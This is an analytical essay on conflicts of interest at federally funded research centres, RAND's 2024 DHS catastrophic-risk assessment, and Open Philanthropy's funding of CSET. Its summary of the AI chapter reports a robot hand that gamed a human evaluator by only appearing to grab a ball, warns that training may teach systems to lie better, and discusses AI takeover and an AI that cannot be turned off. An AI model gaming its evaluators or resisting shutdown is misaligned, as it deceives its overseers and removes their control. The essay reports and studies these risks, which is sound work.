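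IDA had the information it needed to catch the problem. Each year its general counsel summarized the trustees' disclosure forms and sent the summary to the chairman of the board and to Blair, the president, but apparently nobody compared it with the list of studies. In December 2005 Blair withdrew from a study of roadside-bomb jammers because EDO and a Tyco subsidiary made jammers, so he understood the rule.

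Weak checking of trustees' disclosures was an old problem. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) counted 141 trustees of defense FFRDCs in fiscal year 1993, with ties to 447 private firms. The Pentagon's inspector general had found in 1994 that the trustees disclosed their affiliations as required, but that the contracting officers for nine of the ten centers were personally unaware of them. Under *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a section of the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a center whose trustees also sit on defense contractors' boards can receive Pentagon money only if the department has approved its conflict-of-interest policy for those trustees. IDA had an approved policy, so Blair could hold both posts.

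The investigation also found that the Pentagon had formally decided on the multiyear purchase on December 20, 2005, five weeks before it asked IDA for the second study. This matters more for IDA's independence than Blair's shares do. IDA had about four months to assess a decision that its sponsor had already made and put in the president's budget. The Air Force relied on IDA's analysis alone to show substantial savings, so a finding of no savings would have left it without a justification. The conflict rules do not address this kind of pressure, because it comes from the client. There is no evidence that IDA gave in to it.

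### The new rules and the 2008 audit

Pentagon lawyers reviewed the conflict policies at all of the department's FFRDCs after Blair resigned. They considered the policies adequate but wanted them revised, and in January 2007 the department issued a new standard policy. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (2008), the new policy required each center to have rules on gifts, outside activities and financial interests. It also required everyone in a position to influence findings that might affect outside interests to file a financial statement every year.

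GAO reviewed eight FFRDCs sponsored by four departments. All four departments had rules on organizational conflicts, but only Defense and Energy told operators which personal conflicts their policies had to cover. At the one center sponsored by Health and Human Services, the operator required about a fifth of its employees to report activities that might pose a conflict and let most of the others decide when to report. GAO recommended more specific policies at Health and Human Services and at Homeland Security, and both agreed. It also wanted the four departments to compare their practices regularly. According to GAO, the Pentagon organized the first meeting to do so four years later, in December 2012.

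By 2019 the checks at the study centers depended less on each person's judgment. GAO's *Federal Research* (2019) describes automated systems at IDA and RAND that screen staff for conflicts project by project. IDA may waive a financial interest in a single company if it is below $15,000. At EDO's share price in mid-2006, 700 shares would have been worth more than that. One RAND employee inherited stock during a project and sold it. Another left a project because it related to a spouse's commercial work. GAO learned about these cases from the centers' own representatives, so they show that the screening catches some conflicts, but not how many it misses.

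### Why MITRE gave up part of its business

An employee can resolve a conflict by selling shares or leaving a project, but an operator's conflict may come from its other business. The federal ban on competing doesn't cover that business, although a sponsor can demand stricter limits, as the Pentagon did with MITRE in the mid-1990s.

At that time MITRE did about 11 percent of its work through two affiliates outside its FFRDC. Members of Congress worried that such affiliates made FFRDC operators' legal and financial position unclear. The Pentagon told its centers to keep to "core" work, meaning tasks that fitted their mission and needed a special relationship with the sponsor. MITRE proposed a new affiliate for its commercial and other non-FFRDC work. The Pentagon rejected the idea, according to GAO, and MITRE's trustees decided to split the organization in two.

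The new company, Mitretek Systems, took 750 employees and $70 million in contracts. Its projects included the FBI's automated fingerprint system and information technology for the General Services Administration, the Postal Service and the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Nextgov's *Mitre spinoff targets broader client base* (1996). MITRE kept its main clients, the Defense Department and the Federal Aviation Administration. Like MITRE, Mitretek was a nonprofit, but it was not an FFRDC. It had its own trustees and officers, and neither organization could subcontract work to the other, which kept staff and knowledge from defense projects out of the new company.

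Mitretek did not intend to bid against companies either. It planned to negotiate contracts directly with agencies, as MITRE had done. This did not satisfy some vendors, who complained that MITRE had sometimes received work without competition even though an ordinary firm could easily have done it. One executive accepted that the Pentagon needed an unbiased adviser but doubted that most civilian agencies did.

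The separation had drawbacks for the operator. Mitretek's chief executive, Barry Horowitz, said that it could not maintain the quality of its government work without diversifying further, because a wider range of projects helped it attract and keep talented people. He had an interest in saying so, but a 1976 Pentagon report had similarly found that centers that stuck to defense work suffered from inefficiency and poor morale when defense research budgets fell. The report also recommended that MITRE put its non-defense work in a separate organization, which it did twenty years later.

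RAND did not have to split, although its five divisions outside the FFRDCs did about 32 percent of its work, a much larger share than at MITRE. The Bell Report, a 1962 federal review, may help explain why. It concluded that study centers could serve several clients well, while systems engineering organizations were mainly valuable when they served only one. Of the eight operators of defense FFRDCs, only IDA did no outside work in 1996. That kept IDA from doing business with companies like EDO, but it did not affect who paid IDA's president.

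### Why a center cannot also be a rival

Suppose the Pentagon asks an FFRDC to compare two companies' AI systems for a command network. To do this well, the center needs unpublished test results, prices, and perhaps details of how each company trained its model. If the organization that runs the center sold a similar system, it could copy a method, undercut a price, or recommend a test that its own product would pass. The companies would stop sharing their data even without proof that it had done any of this. This is a practical danger because some defense FFRDCs already help evaluate contractors' performance and choose among bids for weapons.

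The Professional Services Council, a trade association for contractors, has argued that ordinary firms can manage these conflicts through contract terms. One common term bars a company that writes the specification for a job from doing the job itself. Such terms work reasonably well for a single purchase. They are much harder to write for an adviser that sees many companies' data over several decades, because its staff will remember what they learned and nobody can list every future sale that knowledge might affect.

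Without competition, however, the government has less evidence that its FFRDC is the best organization for the work. GAO acknowledged that open competition could provide this evidence but thought it would fundamentally change the relationship between a center and its sponsor.

The rules also increase the sponsor's power. Pentagon officials told GAO that a sponsor's partial control over a center's business affairs can limit the risk of organizational conflicts. They are probably right, but the same control lets the sponsor block other sources of income, as it did at MITRE. An operator with no commercial clients is harder for companies to influence but also more dependent on the agency it advises.

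### Whether AI developers can pay

Defense FFRDCs, including those at RAND, MITRE and IDA, cannot do commercial work for AI developers. The Pentagon's current rules, *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), require sponsoring agreements to prohibit commercial work, according to GAO. Centers that work for civilian agencies may have more freedom. GAO reported in 2008 that FFRDCs could work for private companies on the same conditions as for other outside clients.

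MITRE's general counsel restates the federal requirement that a center be free of organizational conflicts in *FFRDCs—A Primer* (2025). A gift from an AI company would be hard to reconcile with that requirement if the center was evaluating the company's products.

The ban on commercial work applies only to the FFRDC, so the rest of the organization that operates it has more freedom to take such work. Conflict-of-interest rules extend further. The Pentagon's agreement with IDA called for a "corporate-wide" conflict policy, and the current rules let sponsors restrict a parent organization when necessary to protect the center's integrity. A large payment from an AI developer to another part of RAND could therefore become a problem for Project AIR FORCE, but someone would have to judge whether it did.

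It is less clear whether any of the three operators has taken an AI developer's money. RAND's *How We're Funded* says that governments, international organizations, universities and other nonprofits pay for most of its research. Companies are not on that list, but they could fund some of the rest. RAND also names the funders whose projects totaled at least $100,000 in fiscal year 2025. One is the BHP Foundation, which the mining company BHP finances, so corporate money can reach RAND through a nonprofit.

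The Pentagon's conflict rules are harder to apply to donors than to employees. They cover officers, trustees, consultants and subcontractors' employees who can influence findings. A donor who had invested in an AI developer such as Anthropic would have to file a form only if he also held one of those positions. Otherwise, the operator would have to treat his gift as a possible organizational conflict.

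Think tanks often publish their donor lists voluntarily, and some also have conflict rules for their staff. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, is subject to the university's financial conflict policy. CSET's *Funding Policy* also requires employees to disclose outside obligations and relationships to their managers. In principle, such rules could reveal a directorship like Blair's as effectively as IDA's rules did.

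The two kinds of organization differ more in what happens after someone breaks a rule. The Pentagon's inspector general could investigate IDA because its sponsoring agreement and task orders allowed it, and he took Blair's testimony under oath. A reader who distrusts a think tank's donor list has no comparable way to check it. But the official investigation began only after a newspaper and a watchdog group had exposed the conflict. EDO's shares traded publicly, so they could see what Blair owned in its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A director's stake in a privately held AI company would usually not appear in any such public record.

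## The 2024 federal assessment of global catastrophic risk

In 2022 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the risk of human extinction, and the department paid RAND to do much of the work. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards, including artificial intelligence. The researchers worked at the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) that RAND runs for DHS. The assessment is the clearest public case of an FFRDC studying catastrophic risk from AI with government money.

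### What Congress asked for

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on December 23, 2022, as part of that year's defense authorization act. Its definitions are now in the *Domestic Security* title of the U.S. Code. The act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction".

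Congress's definition of existential risk is narrower than the one many philosophers use. Nick Bostrom, whose work started much of the academic research on the subject, also includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as under a badly programmed superintelligence. An AI takeover that left people alive but powerless would count as existential under his definition but only as catastrophic under Congress's.

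The Act's examples of catastrophic threats are nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid or comet impacts, abrupt climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from "emerging technologies". It does not mention AI.

The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, had to coordinate the assessment with senior officials from across the government, including the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, NASA and the White House science office. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary had one year to report to four congressional committees and must submit a new report every ten years after that. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also analyze the most worrying individual threats, but the department has to give estimates for these only where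 they are "reasonably feasible and credible", an exception that does not apply to the total.

The Act sets aside no money for the assessment and gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the work.

### From the Act to a task order

The department's Science and Technology Directorate and FEMA asked RAND's center for help, and the directorate sponsored the study through a single task order. The order probably dates from fiscal year 2023, judging by its number, so the department probably acted within about nine months of the Act's passage.

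Willis and colleagues interpreted "emerging technologies" as AI and synthetic biology, and they put synthetic biology in the chapter on pandemics. Their preface also lists AI among the subjects that the department and FEMA wanted the study to focus on. Officials or researchers, not Congress, therefore decided that AI should have its own chapter. They could have chosen nanotechnology, or written a few pages about new technologies in general.

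The Secretary's report to Congress was due by December 23, 2023. RAND announced its study ten months after that deadline, in a newsletter dated October 31, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). Formally, though, the study was only an aid to the department's response, and it carries a notice that the results do not necessarily reflect DHS policy.

### How RAND did the study

The study is a literature review. The team searched research databases by keyword, read unclassified work on each hazard, and summarized it under the same questions: what could cause the catastrophe, how it would do harm, how the risk might change over the next decade, and what anyone could do about it.

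RAND used only unclassified and nonsensitive sources, giving up an FFRDC's privileged access to information. This hardly matters for supervolcanoes but may matter a good deal for AI, because developers and intelligence agencies know things about AI systems that they don't publish. But the choice made it easy to release the whole report, which RAND did without restricting its distribution.

The team looked at four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities, such as people's control over their surroundings. Counting only deaths could have missed some of the worst outcomes from AI, since an AI system might take power without killing many people.

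The report also covers the moral argument for giving extinction special attention. It cites an estimate by the philosopher William MacAskill that, under certain assumptions, another 80 trillion people might live in the future. If so, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 80 million future lives on average. Jason Matheny, who was RAND's president when the report came out, had argued that preventing extinction could be very valuable even if extinction was very unlikely. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that reasoning like this would create a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Others worry that talk of extinction from AI distracts governments from harms AI already causes, such as invasions of privacy.

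Willis and colleagues took no side because they wanted an approach that people with any of these views could accept. That makes sense in a report for a department that has to work with both parties. But their approach leaves out one of the main reasons for spending money on a risk whose probability is small or unknown.

### Why the report does not focus on probabilities

Willis and colleagues give some probabilities for the catastrophes, but explain that these are not the assessment's main product. They think the evidence is too thin for several of the hazards, since AI is new, supereruptions are rare, and scientists do not understand extreme climate change well. They also think experts' best guesses would deserve too little confidence to solve this problem.

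The assessment also argues that the six risks come from such different processes that comparing their probabilities would be more misleading than informative. A 1 percent risk calculated from asteroid orbits would look the same as one taken from an opinion survey. The assessment instead describes how each catastrophe might unfold, which helps planners see where they could intervene.

Statisticians usually call uncertainty "epistemic" when it comes from a lack of knowledge and "aleatory" when it comes from chance, so research can reduce only the first kind. Willis and colleagues use the words almost the other way round, with "epistemic" for things that nobody can know. The difference matters for AI because much of the uncertainty about whether an AI system would resist human control comes from a lack of knowledge, and experiments can reduce it. The report does recommend more research on AI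 safety, so the team evidently didn't think the whole subject was unknowable.

The argument against relying on probabilities is reasonable, but Congress had asked for expert estimates, and knowing how far experts disagree can be useful. The nuclear chapter, for example, has a table of thirteen estimates. One group of experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8 percent, while a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 4 percent. For human extinction from nuclear war, the same groups gave 0.55 and 0.074 percent.

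### AI compared with nuclear war and asteroids

The next table condenses RAND's findings on three of the six hazards.

| | AI | Nuclear war | Asteroids and comets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst consequences | Makes nuclear war, pandemics and climate change worse; could destabilize society or disempower people | Hundreds of millions dead directly and billions indirectly; losses in the hundreds of trillions of dollars | Global devastation and possible extinction |
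| Likelihood | Deeply uncertain | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | 30 meters wide: about every 100 years; 300 meters: every 100,000 years; 3,000 meters: every 10 million years |
| Evidence | Little data and little rigorous modeling | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Next ten years | Increasing | Increasing | Constant or decreasing |
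| Response and recovery | Not applicable | Stockpile food and medicine; plan for continuity of government | Coordinate planetary defense; prepare evacuations |

A table in the report's last chapter describes the risk from AI as "increasing." The text beside the table puts AI in its own category because uncertainties make it hard to tell how the risk will change.

Congress wanted figures for 30 years, which are easy to calculate when an event's average rate is known. If an event happens at random once every *T* years on average, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − *e*<sup>−30/*T*</sup>. This gives 26 percent for an asteroid that could devastate a city, 0.03 percent for one that could devastate a country, and about three in a million for one that could devastate the world. For a supereruption, which RAND expects about every 15,000 years, the chance is 0.2 percent.

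The same calculation can be done for nuclear war. Hellman, the Stanford professor, put the risk at around 1 percent a year, which also comes to 26 percent over 30 years. His range of 0.3 to 3 percent a year gives anything from 9 to 60 percent. The nuclear figure is much less meaningful because it rests largely on one man's judgment, rather than on physical evidence like the figure for a small asteroid, so RAND was right that putting the two side by side could mislead people.

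The AI chapter reports a few surveys instead of a rate. In 2022, 559 machine learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Similar surveys produced estimates of 5 percent in 2016 and 2 percent in 2019. In a separate study, a group of 80 people, including 32 with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent. Unlike the nuclear chapter, the AI chapter does not compare experts with superforecasters.

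The report's summary and conclusions do not give the total that the Act requires. Combining the 5 percent for AI by 2050, the nuclear experts' 3.4 percent for a catastrophe by the same year, and the small chance of a supereruption gives about 8 percent if the risks are independent. This leaves out pandemics and climate change. With the superforecasters' nuclear figure of 0.83 percent, the total falls to about 6 percent. Nearly all of it comes from the two numbers with the weakest evidence, so it is a poor basis for planning. But even a crude total would have made it clear to Congress that, on current estimates, the largest risks come from people rather than asteroids or volcanoes.

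### What the AI chapter covers

Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop wrote the project's chapter on AI, which is sixteen pages long, somewhat longer than the one on nuclear war. They mainly argue that AI has no physical effect of its own and is dangerous because it makes other risks worse. Someone could use it deliberately to cause a catastrophe, or people could give it control of something important and find that its goals differ from theirs.

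The chapter explains the second problem fairly well. Developers train an AI system to score well on a measure that is rarely exactly what they want. In a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grab a ball, with a human observer judging whether it succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grab the ball. Punishing a system for lying can go wrong in the same way, because developers can punish only the lies they detect, so the training may teach the system to lie better.

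The chapter describes three ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. A badly designed system in the chain of command might cause a launch that no human intended, though this is the least likely of the three. An AI system could also wrongly warn a president of an attack, or a government might trust its AI so much that it believed a first strike could destroy all of an enemy's missiles. The last danger is a new version of one RAND warned about in the 1950s, that vulnerable bombers would tempt the Soviet Union to attack.

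The treatment of pandemics is also balanced. In 2022, researchers reported that an AI model meant for drug discovery had produced designs for chemical weapons when they rewarded it for toxicity. One of them said this was fairly easy to replicate. But making a molecule is different from designing one, and the chapter states clearly that information alone is not enough to produce a chemical or biological weapon.

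Other parts are weaker. The main example of economic disruption is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of faulty software, which was far from a global catastrophe. The chapter also puts the chance of AI causing an environmental catastrophe at about the same as the chance of humans causing one, an estimate of little use to planners.

### Two paragraphs on losing control

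The assessment devotes two paragraphs to the possibility that AI takes over and disempowers humanity. The first mentions *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*, then outlines the argument that a system more capable than people, with different goals, could be impossible to control. The second concludes that the likelihood over a century is unknowable, but finds "no compelling evidence" that a takeover could happen within 30 years.

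That conclusion is important because 30 years is the period Congress asked about. Its footnote cites a news article about AI consciousness and a paper arguing that some apparently sudden jumps in the abilities of language models result from how researchers measure them. Neither does much to support the claim. An AI would not need to be conscious to take control of something, and a system that improves steadily can still become very capable.

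It also fits poorly with the rest of the report. Willis and colleagues warn elsewhere that low confidence does not mean low probability. They call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, a technical term for cases where analysts don't know or can't agree on how a process works, what the odds are, or how to value the outcomes. A lack of compelling evidence that something will happen is compatible with deep uncertainty, but a busy official could easily read it as reassurance.

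The nuclear chapter covers extinction much better. It starts with a 1976 estimate by the physicist Bernard Feld that a ground-level explosion with one megaton of fission yield would spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometers. On that basis, 60,000 such weapons could cover all the land on earth, and the Cold War superpowers could have built that many. The chapter also considers Kahn's idea of a doomsday machine, a weapon built to kill everyone, and finds that it might be physically possible. It concludes that existing arsenals are unlikely to cause extinction, but that larger or purpose-built ones might.

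The nuclear chapter also has no direct evidence for its doomsday machine scenario, since nobody has ever seen such a machine, but it works out what would have to be true for everyone to die. The AI chapter raises the question of what a highly capable AI would need to do to cause a global catastrophe, but does not try to answer it. It dismisses the existing hypotheses as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

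In RAND's defense, physicists understood fallout well by 1976, and there was no comparable theory of how an AI system might take power. RAND also admits in the AI chapter how little evidence there was, and notes that hundreds of experts and public figures had called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Still, a serious study of an extreme outcome has to examine how it might come about, and unlike the nuclear chapter, the AI chapter mostly doesn't.

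### Pausing AI, and recovering from it

The report lists two ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely: developing safe and trustworthy systems and pausing AI development until safety protocols are in place. The second is surprising in a study that a federal department paid for. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the chapter describes favorably, called for standards and for developers to share test results with the government, but it did not call for a pause.

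RAND did not recommend a pause, and none of the report's five recommendations mentions one. The chapter presents a pause as the view of people who think the dangers are too great and the safeguards too weak. It does not discuss who would enforce a pause, how long it would last, or what to do about countries that refused. The same table of options includes stratospheric tents to contain the material from a supervolcano, so an option could be listed without much support.

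The table marks AI as "not applicable" for response and recovery because how a catastrophe might happen is too uncertain. It also lists nothing for reducing the severity of the effects. This is probably the report's worst mistake for its client, FEMA, whose job is largely response and recovery. An official there could conclude that AI is not the agency's responsibility.

RAND's reason is also unconvincing. If AI mainly makes other catastrophes worse, preparations for those catastrophes apply to AI too. A city whose power grid has failed needs water and food whether the cause was a storm, a hacker or an AI system. RAND itself recommends scenarios, games and exercises to prepare for risks that nobody can predict well, and gives AI as an example. FEMA could have started with an exercise in which an AI system that controls part of the grid stops following instructions and nobody can safely turn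 it off.

### Reception and the steps the Act requires next

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute, a donor-funded think tank in Washington, wrote about the report two weeks after its publication. In *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke (2024) called some of the report's conclusions important and one surprising. He presented the report as the department's own assessment, though he made clear in a note that RAND's center had carried it out. Treating it as the department's own is natural because it was written to meet a legal duty, even if the department did not have to agree with it.

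The Act requires the department to follow the assessment with an annex to each of the federal government's interagency operational plans, setting out a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. Under the U.S. Code, planners must assume that much of the country's critical infrastructure has failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces can offer little help. These assumptions would fit a severe AI catastrophe fairly well, which is another reason to doubt that recovery is "not applicable".

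After the department adds the annex, FEMA has a year to test the strategy in an exercise, and the department has another year to report the results to Congress. But the Act sets no date for the annex, so the department can delay both deadlines by not writing it. Whether the department writes the annex, and whether the annex covers AI, is a better measure of its interest in AI than the RAND report.

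The next full assessment isn't due until December 2033. A ten-year interval is sensible for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI. The chapter's examples of language models include GPT-4 and PaLM, which were already out of date by 2026. RAND returned to the subject sooner, in a different division from the one that runs the homeland security center. In September 2026, RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology featured a paper on American strategy for artificial superintelligence, which the 2024 report had treated as largely speculative.

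### Whether Congress or the sponsor made the room

The department had some interest in comparing very different dangers before Congress told it to. In 2016 its policy office asked RAND to identify the greatest natural and man-made risks to homeland security. That study was about threats to the United States, and FEMA's regular risk assessments also concentrate on national effects. Congress widened the question to the whole world and put human extinction into the law. In 1958, by contrast, Congress had barred federal money for studies of surrender.

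Congress did not specifically tell anyone to study AI. The department and FEMA deserve some credit for covering it, since the Act's vague wording would have let them avoid the subject. RAND probably decided to give loss of control only two paragraphs.

It also helped that the subject did not threaten the Department of Homeland Security, which did not build the leading AI systems. A warning about those systems would not have put a major program at risk, and might even have brought the department new responsibilities. The Air Force would have had much more to lose from a study that found its own AI systems dangerous. The report therefore shows that a sponsor will pay for research on AI catastrophe when the law requires it, but it is weak evidence that a sponsor would accept findings that harmed its own interests.

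An order from Congress gets a topic studied even when no official would have proposed it, as can happen at the Air Force. But this order produced one report, with the next due nine years later. RAND recommended a larger federal research program on catastrophic risks to fill the gap. RAND would be well placed to win some of that work, but the recommendation was still sensible, because a researcher who wanted to improve on those two paragraphs would need funding before 2033.

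## Georgetown's CSET and dependence on one donor

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank whose first subject was AI. The 2022 Act required an assessment of catastrophic risk, but no law required CSET's work, and no government office had to approve its topics. By its own account, CSET quickly became the largest research organization in the world working on AI policy. Open Philanthropy provided most of its money for its first five years.

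### How large the donor's share was

According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Open Philanthropy funded CSET "almost entirely" at the time and gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The recorded grants total slightly more. The first two grants in the table come from Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* and its record of a later grant, and the other two from Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* and a companion record. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

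| Awarded | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55.00 million | Launching CSET, over five years |
| January 2021 | $8.00 million | General support |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million | General support, over three years |
| Probably 2021 | $3.33 million | Research on risky biology, over three years |
| Total | $105.25 million | |

The Examiner seems to have missed the $8 million grant, since the other three come to $97.25 million. It is also slightly misleading to say that CSET received the money by 2021. When CSET announced the increase that year, it said the total of more than $100 million covered 2019 to 2025.

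It is harder to check whether CSET's funding came "almost entirely" from Open Philanthropy, because CSET reports its other donors' gifts as ranges. In its annual report, CSET (2023) listed Open Philanthropy as giving more than $100 million and the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation as giving between $1 million and $6 million each. Nine more donors had given less than $1 million each. Based on the reported ranges, these twelve donors gave between about $4.8 million and $22.4 million in total, so Open Philanthropy's share was between 82 and 96 percent. Its share was probably near the top of that range in the early years, when the main other donor was Hewlett, which made a $2 million grant in November 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*.

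### How far CSET has diversified

In the 2023 report Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director, promised to diversify its funding. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) names several new donors, including Microsoft, Google Research, the National Science Foundation and a safety fund set up by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The top band on the donor list also changed, from "$100,000,000+" to "$10,000,000+". Open Philanthropy was still the only donor in that band, but the new list alone does not show how much larger its gifts were than other donors'.

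CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists thirteen donors who gave in 2025, and Open Philanthropy is not one of them. Only Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and an individual, Craig Falls, gave $1 million or more. The other eleven gave at most $4.4 million in total. Open Philanthropy's grants had averaged $15 million a year over the seven years they covered, so Google.org and Falls would have had to give more than $10 million together to make up the difference. CSET has found more donors, but they may not have replaced Open Philanthropy's money. CSET may also still have been spending older grants.

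Some of the new donors sell the technology that CSET studies. Nvidia gave less than $15,000 in 2025, too little to matter much to CSET, but CSET publishes research on whether the United States should restrict exports of Nvidia's chips. A defense FFRDC could not do commercial work for such a company, whereas CSET can accept its gift and relies on its own safeguards. CSET says it keeps an internal register of employees' outside interests, reviews it when projects begin, and may take people off a project.

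### Why Open Philanthropy paid for it

Open Philanthropy began as a way for Good Ventures to give away Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* When it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, the organization noted that Moskovitz and Tuna have committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports giving more than $4 billion since 2014, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts its spending on AI safety at more than $580 million.

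When it announced the Georgetown grant, Open Philanthropy said it expected AI to be good for society on the whole, but was worried about accidents and "emergent effects", which arise from a whole system rather than any one part of it. An arms race is an example, since each country may be acting sensibly while all of them become less safe. Open Philanthropy thought national security officials focused too much on technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents and could make them more likely if governments pursued it single-mindedly. It took much of this from *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about the report, and Danzig later became a small donor to CSET.

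Open Philanthropy describes its grantmaking as "hits-based", meaning it accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. This approach relies heavily on choosing the right people. Open Philanthropy talked to defense, intelligence and policy leaders about Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organization, and became CSET's first director. It concluded that he was respected and "unusually attentive" to the risks of new technology, and that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later gave RAND money to spend at Matheny's discretion, again citing his past work.

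The grants came with few visible conditions. Only the biology grant, about 3 percent of the total, paid for a particular research project. Murdick said in 2021 that the funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without short-term deliverables. The public description of the founding grant mentions no right for the donor to approve topics or see drafts. CSET's policy is to base its agenda on policymakers' questions and its staff's ideas.

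The most specific condition was that Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He joined the White House in March 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million. Murdick, a member of the founding team, was in charge by then, so the donor evidently trusted the team as well as its first director. Still, a think tank's funding is hardly secure when its main donor has said publicly that it might stop giving if one person resigns.

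### What CSET published

CSET published some work on AI accidents, arms races and the loss of human control, but much more on chips, skilled workers and China. If Open Philanthropy had dictated the agenda, one would expect many reports on the first three subjects.

CSET mapped the supply chains for advanced chips and identified where the United States and its allies could limit China's access to the equipment for making them. It says this work informed several administrations and helped lay the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidized American chip production. Other CSET researchers studied immigration, technical training and the supply of AI talent. By the end of 2023 CSET had translated 510 foreign documents, most of them Chinese. In 2025 it examined nearly 3,000 contract awards to see which companies were supplying AI to China's armed forces.

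In 2023, one of CSET's five lines of research dealt with accidents, testing and why AI systems fail. Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase, for instance, proposed a way to define and classify the harms AI systems cause, including harms already occurring. CSET's four most widely read publications of 2024 were about how language models work, the Army's use of AI, obstacles to China's military AI, and Huawei's chips.

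CSET's work most closely related to catastrophic risk has come mostly from workshops. In July 2023 it held one with Google DeepMind on the risks of the most advanced models. In the summer of 2025 it held a closed workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, where it looked for points on which experts who disagreed strongly could still agree. CSET has also made grants to outside researchers, some of whom worked on making general-purpose AI systems behave as intended. But none of its annual reports for 2023 to 2025 highlights a study of human extinction. CSET only partly passes the test of whether somebody studies the extreme outcomes themselves, even though its main donor cared a good deal about them.

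Much of CSET's research was about keeping America's technological lead over China, a subject that Open Philanthropy thought officials already overemphasized, so the donor probably wasn't choosing the topics. Chip controls could still suit a donor who fears AI, because a government that knows where the advanced chips are can more easily regulate the people who use them. But they also suit officials who want to stay ahead of China, and CSET took many of its questions from officials.

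CSET also questioned the idea, popular among people worried about AI risk, that AI progress depends mainly on computing power. It surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and reported that "the main resource is the human". In 2023 Murdick wrote that policy discussion of computing power and AI governance could drift toward groupthink. These views were at least mildly unwelcome to people who wanted to regulate AI through the chips used to train it. CSET's independence would have faced a much harder test if it had found the danger of an AI catastrophe negligible and then asked Open Philanthropy to renew its funding.

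Toner became interim executive director in September 2025, and one of her four priorities for 2026 is to do more on the security and governance of the most advanced AI. CSET's agenda has moved somewhat closer to Open Philanthropy's concerns, even though Open Philanthropy no longer appears among the year's donors. The rapid progress of AI may explain this shift on its own. But Toner also helped found CSET with Open Philanthropy's money, and a donor's choice of people can still affect an organization after the grants end.

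### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

One of CSET's original goals was to prepare people for key policy jobs. By 2021, its former employees were working at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has claimed some credit for such results. In a 2024 post quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, he wrote that without the efforts of Open Philanthropy's grantees, fewer people with AI experience would have been in a position to help after ChatGPT appeared, and policymakers would have acted more slowly.

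Brendan Bordelon of Politico criticized Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). His main example was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that he said Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022 with nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Horizon paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including CSET. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fellow who had come directly from OpenAI worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal while he was proposing that the government license developers of advanced AI.

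Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply, and that attention to speculative dangers would distract from problems such as bias and loss of privacy. Tim Stretton of POGO, the watchdog group that had investigated Blair at IDA, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that neither screened fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, and Horizon said it did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, added that licensing would impose costs mainly on the largest companies, giving smaller competitors an advantage. The claim about screening is somewhat hard to reconcile with a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022, which said the program would consider candidates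 who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". It also said the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. People can be interested in a risk without believing it is high, though the two often go together.

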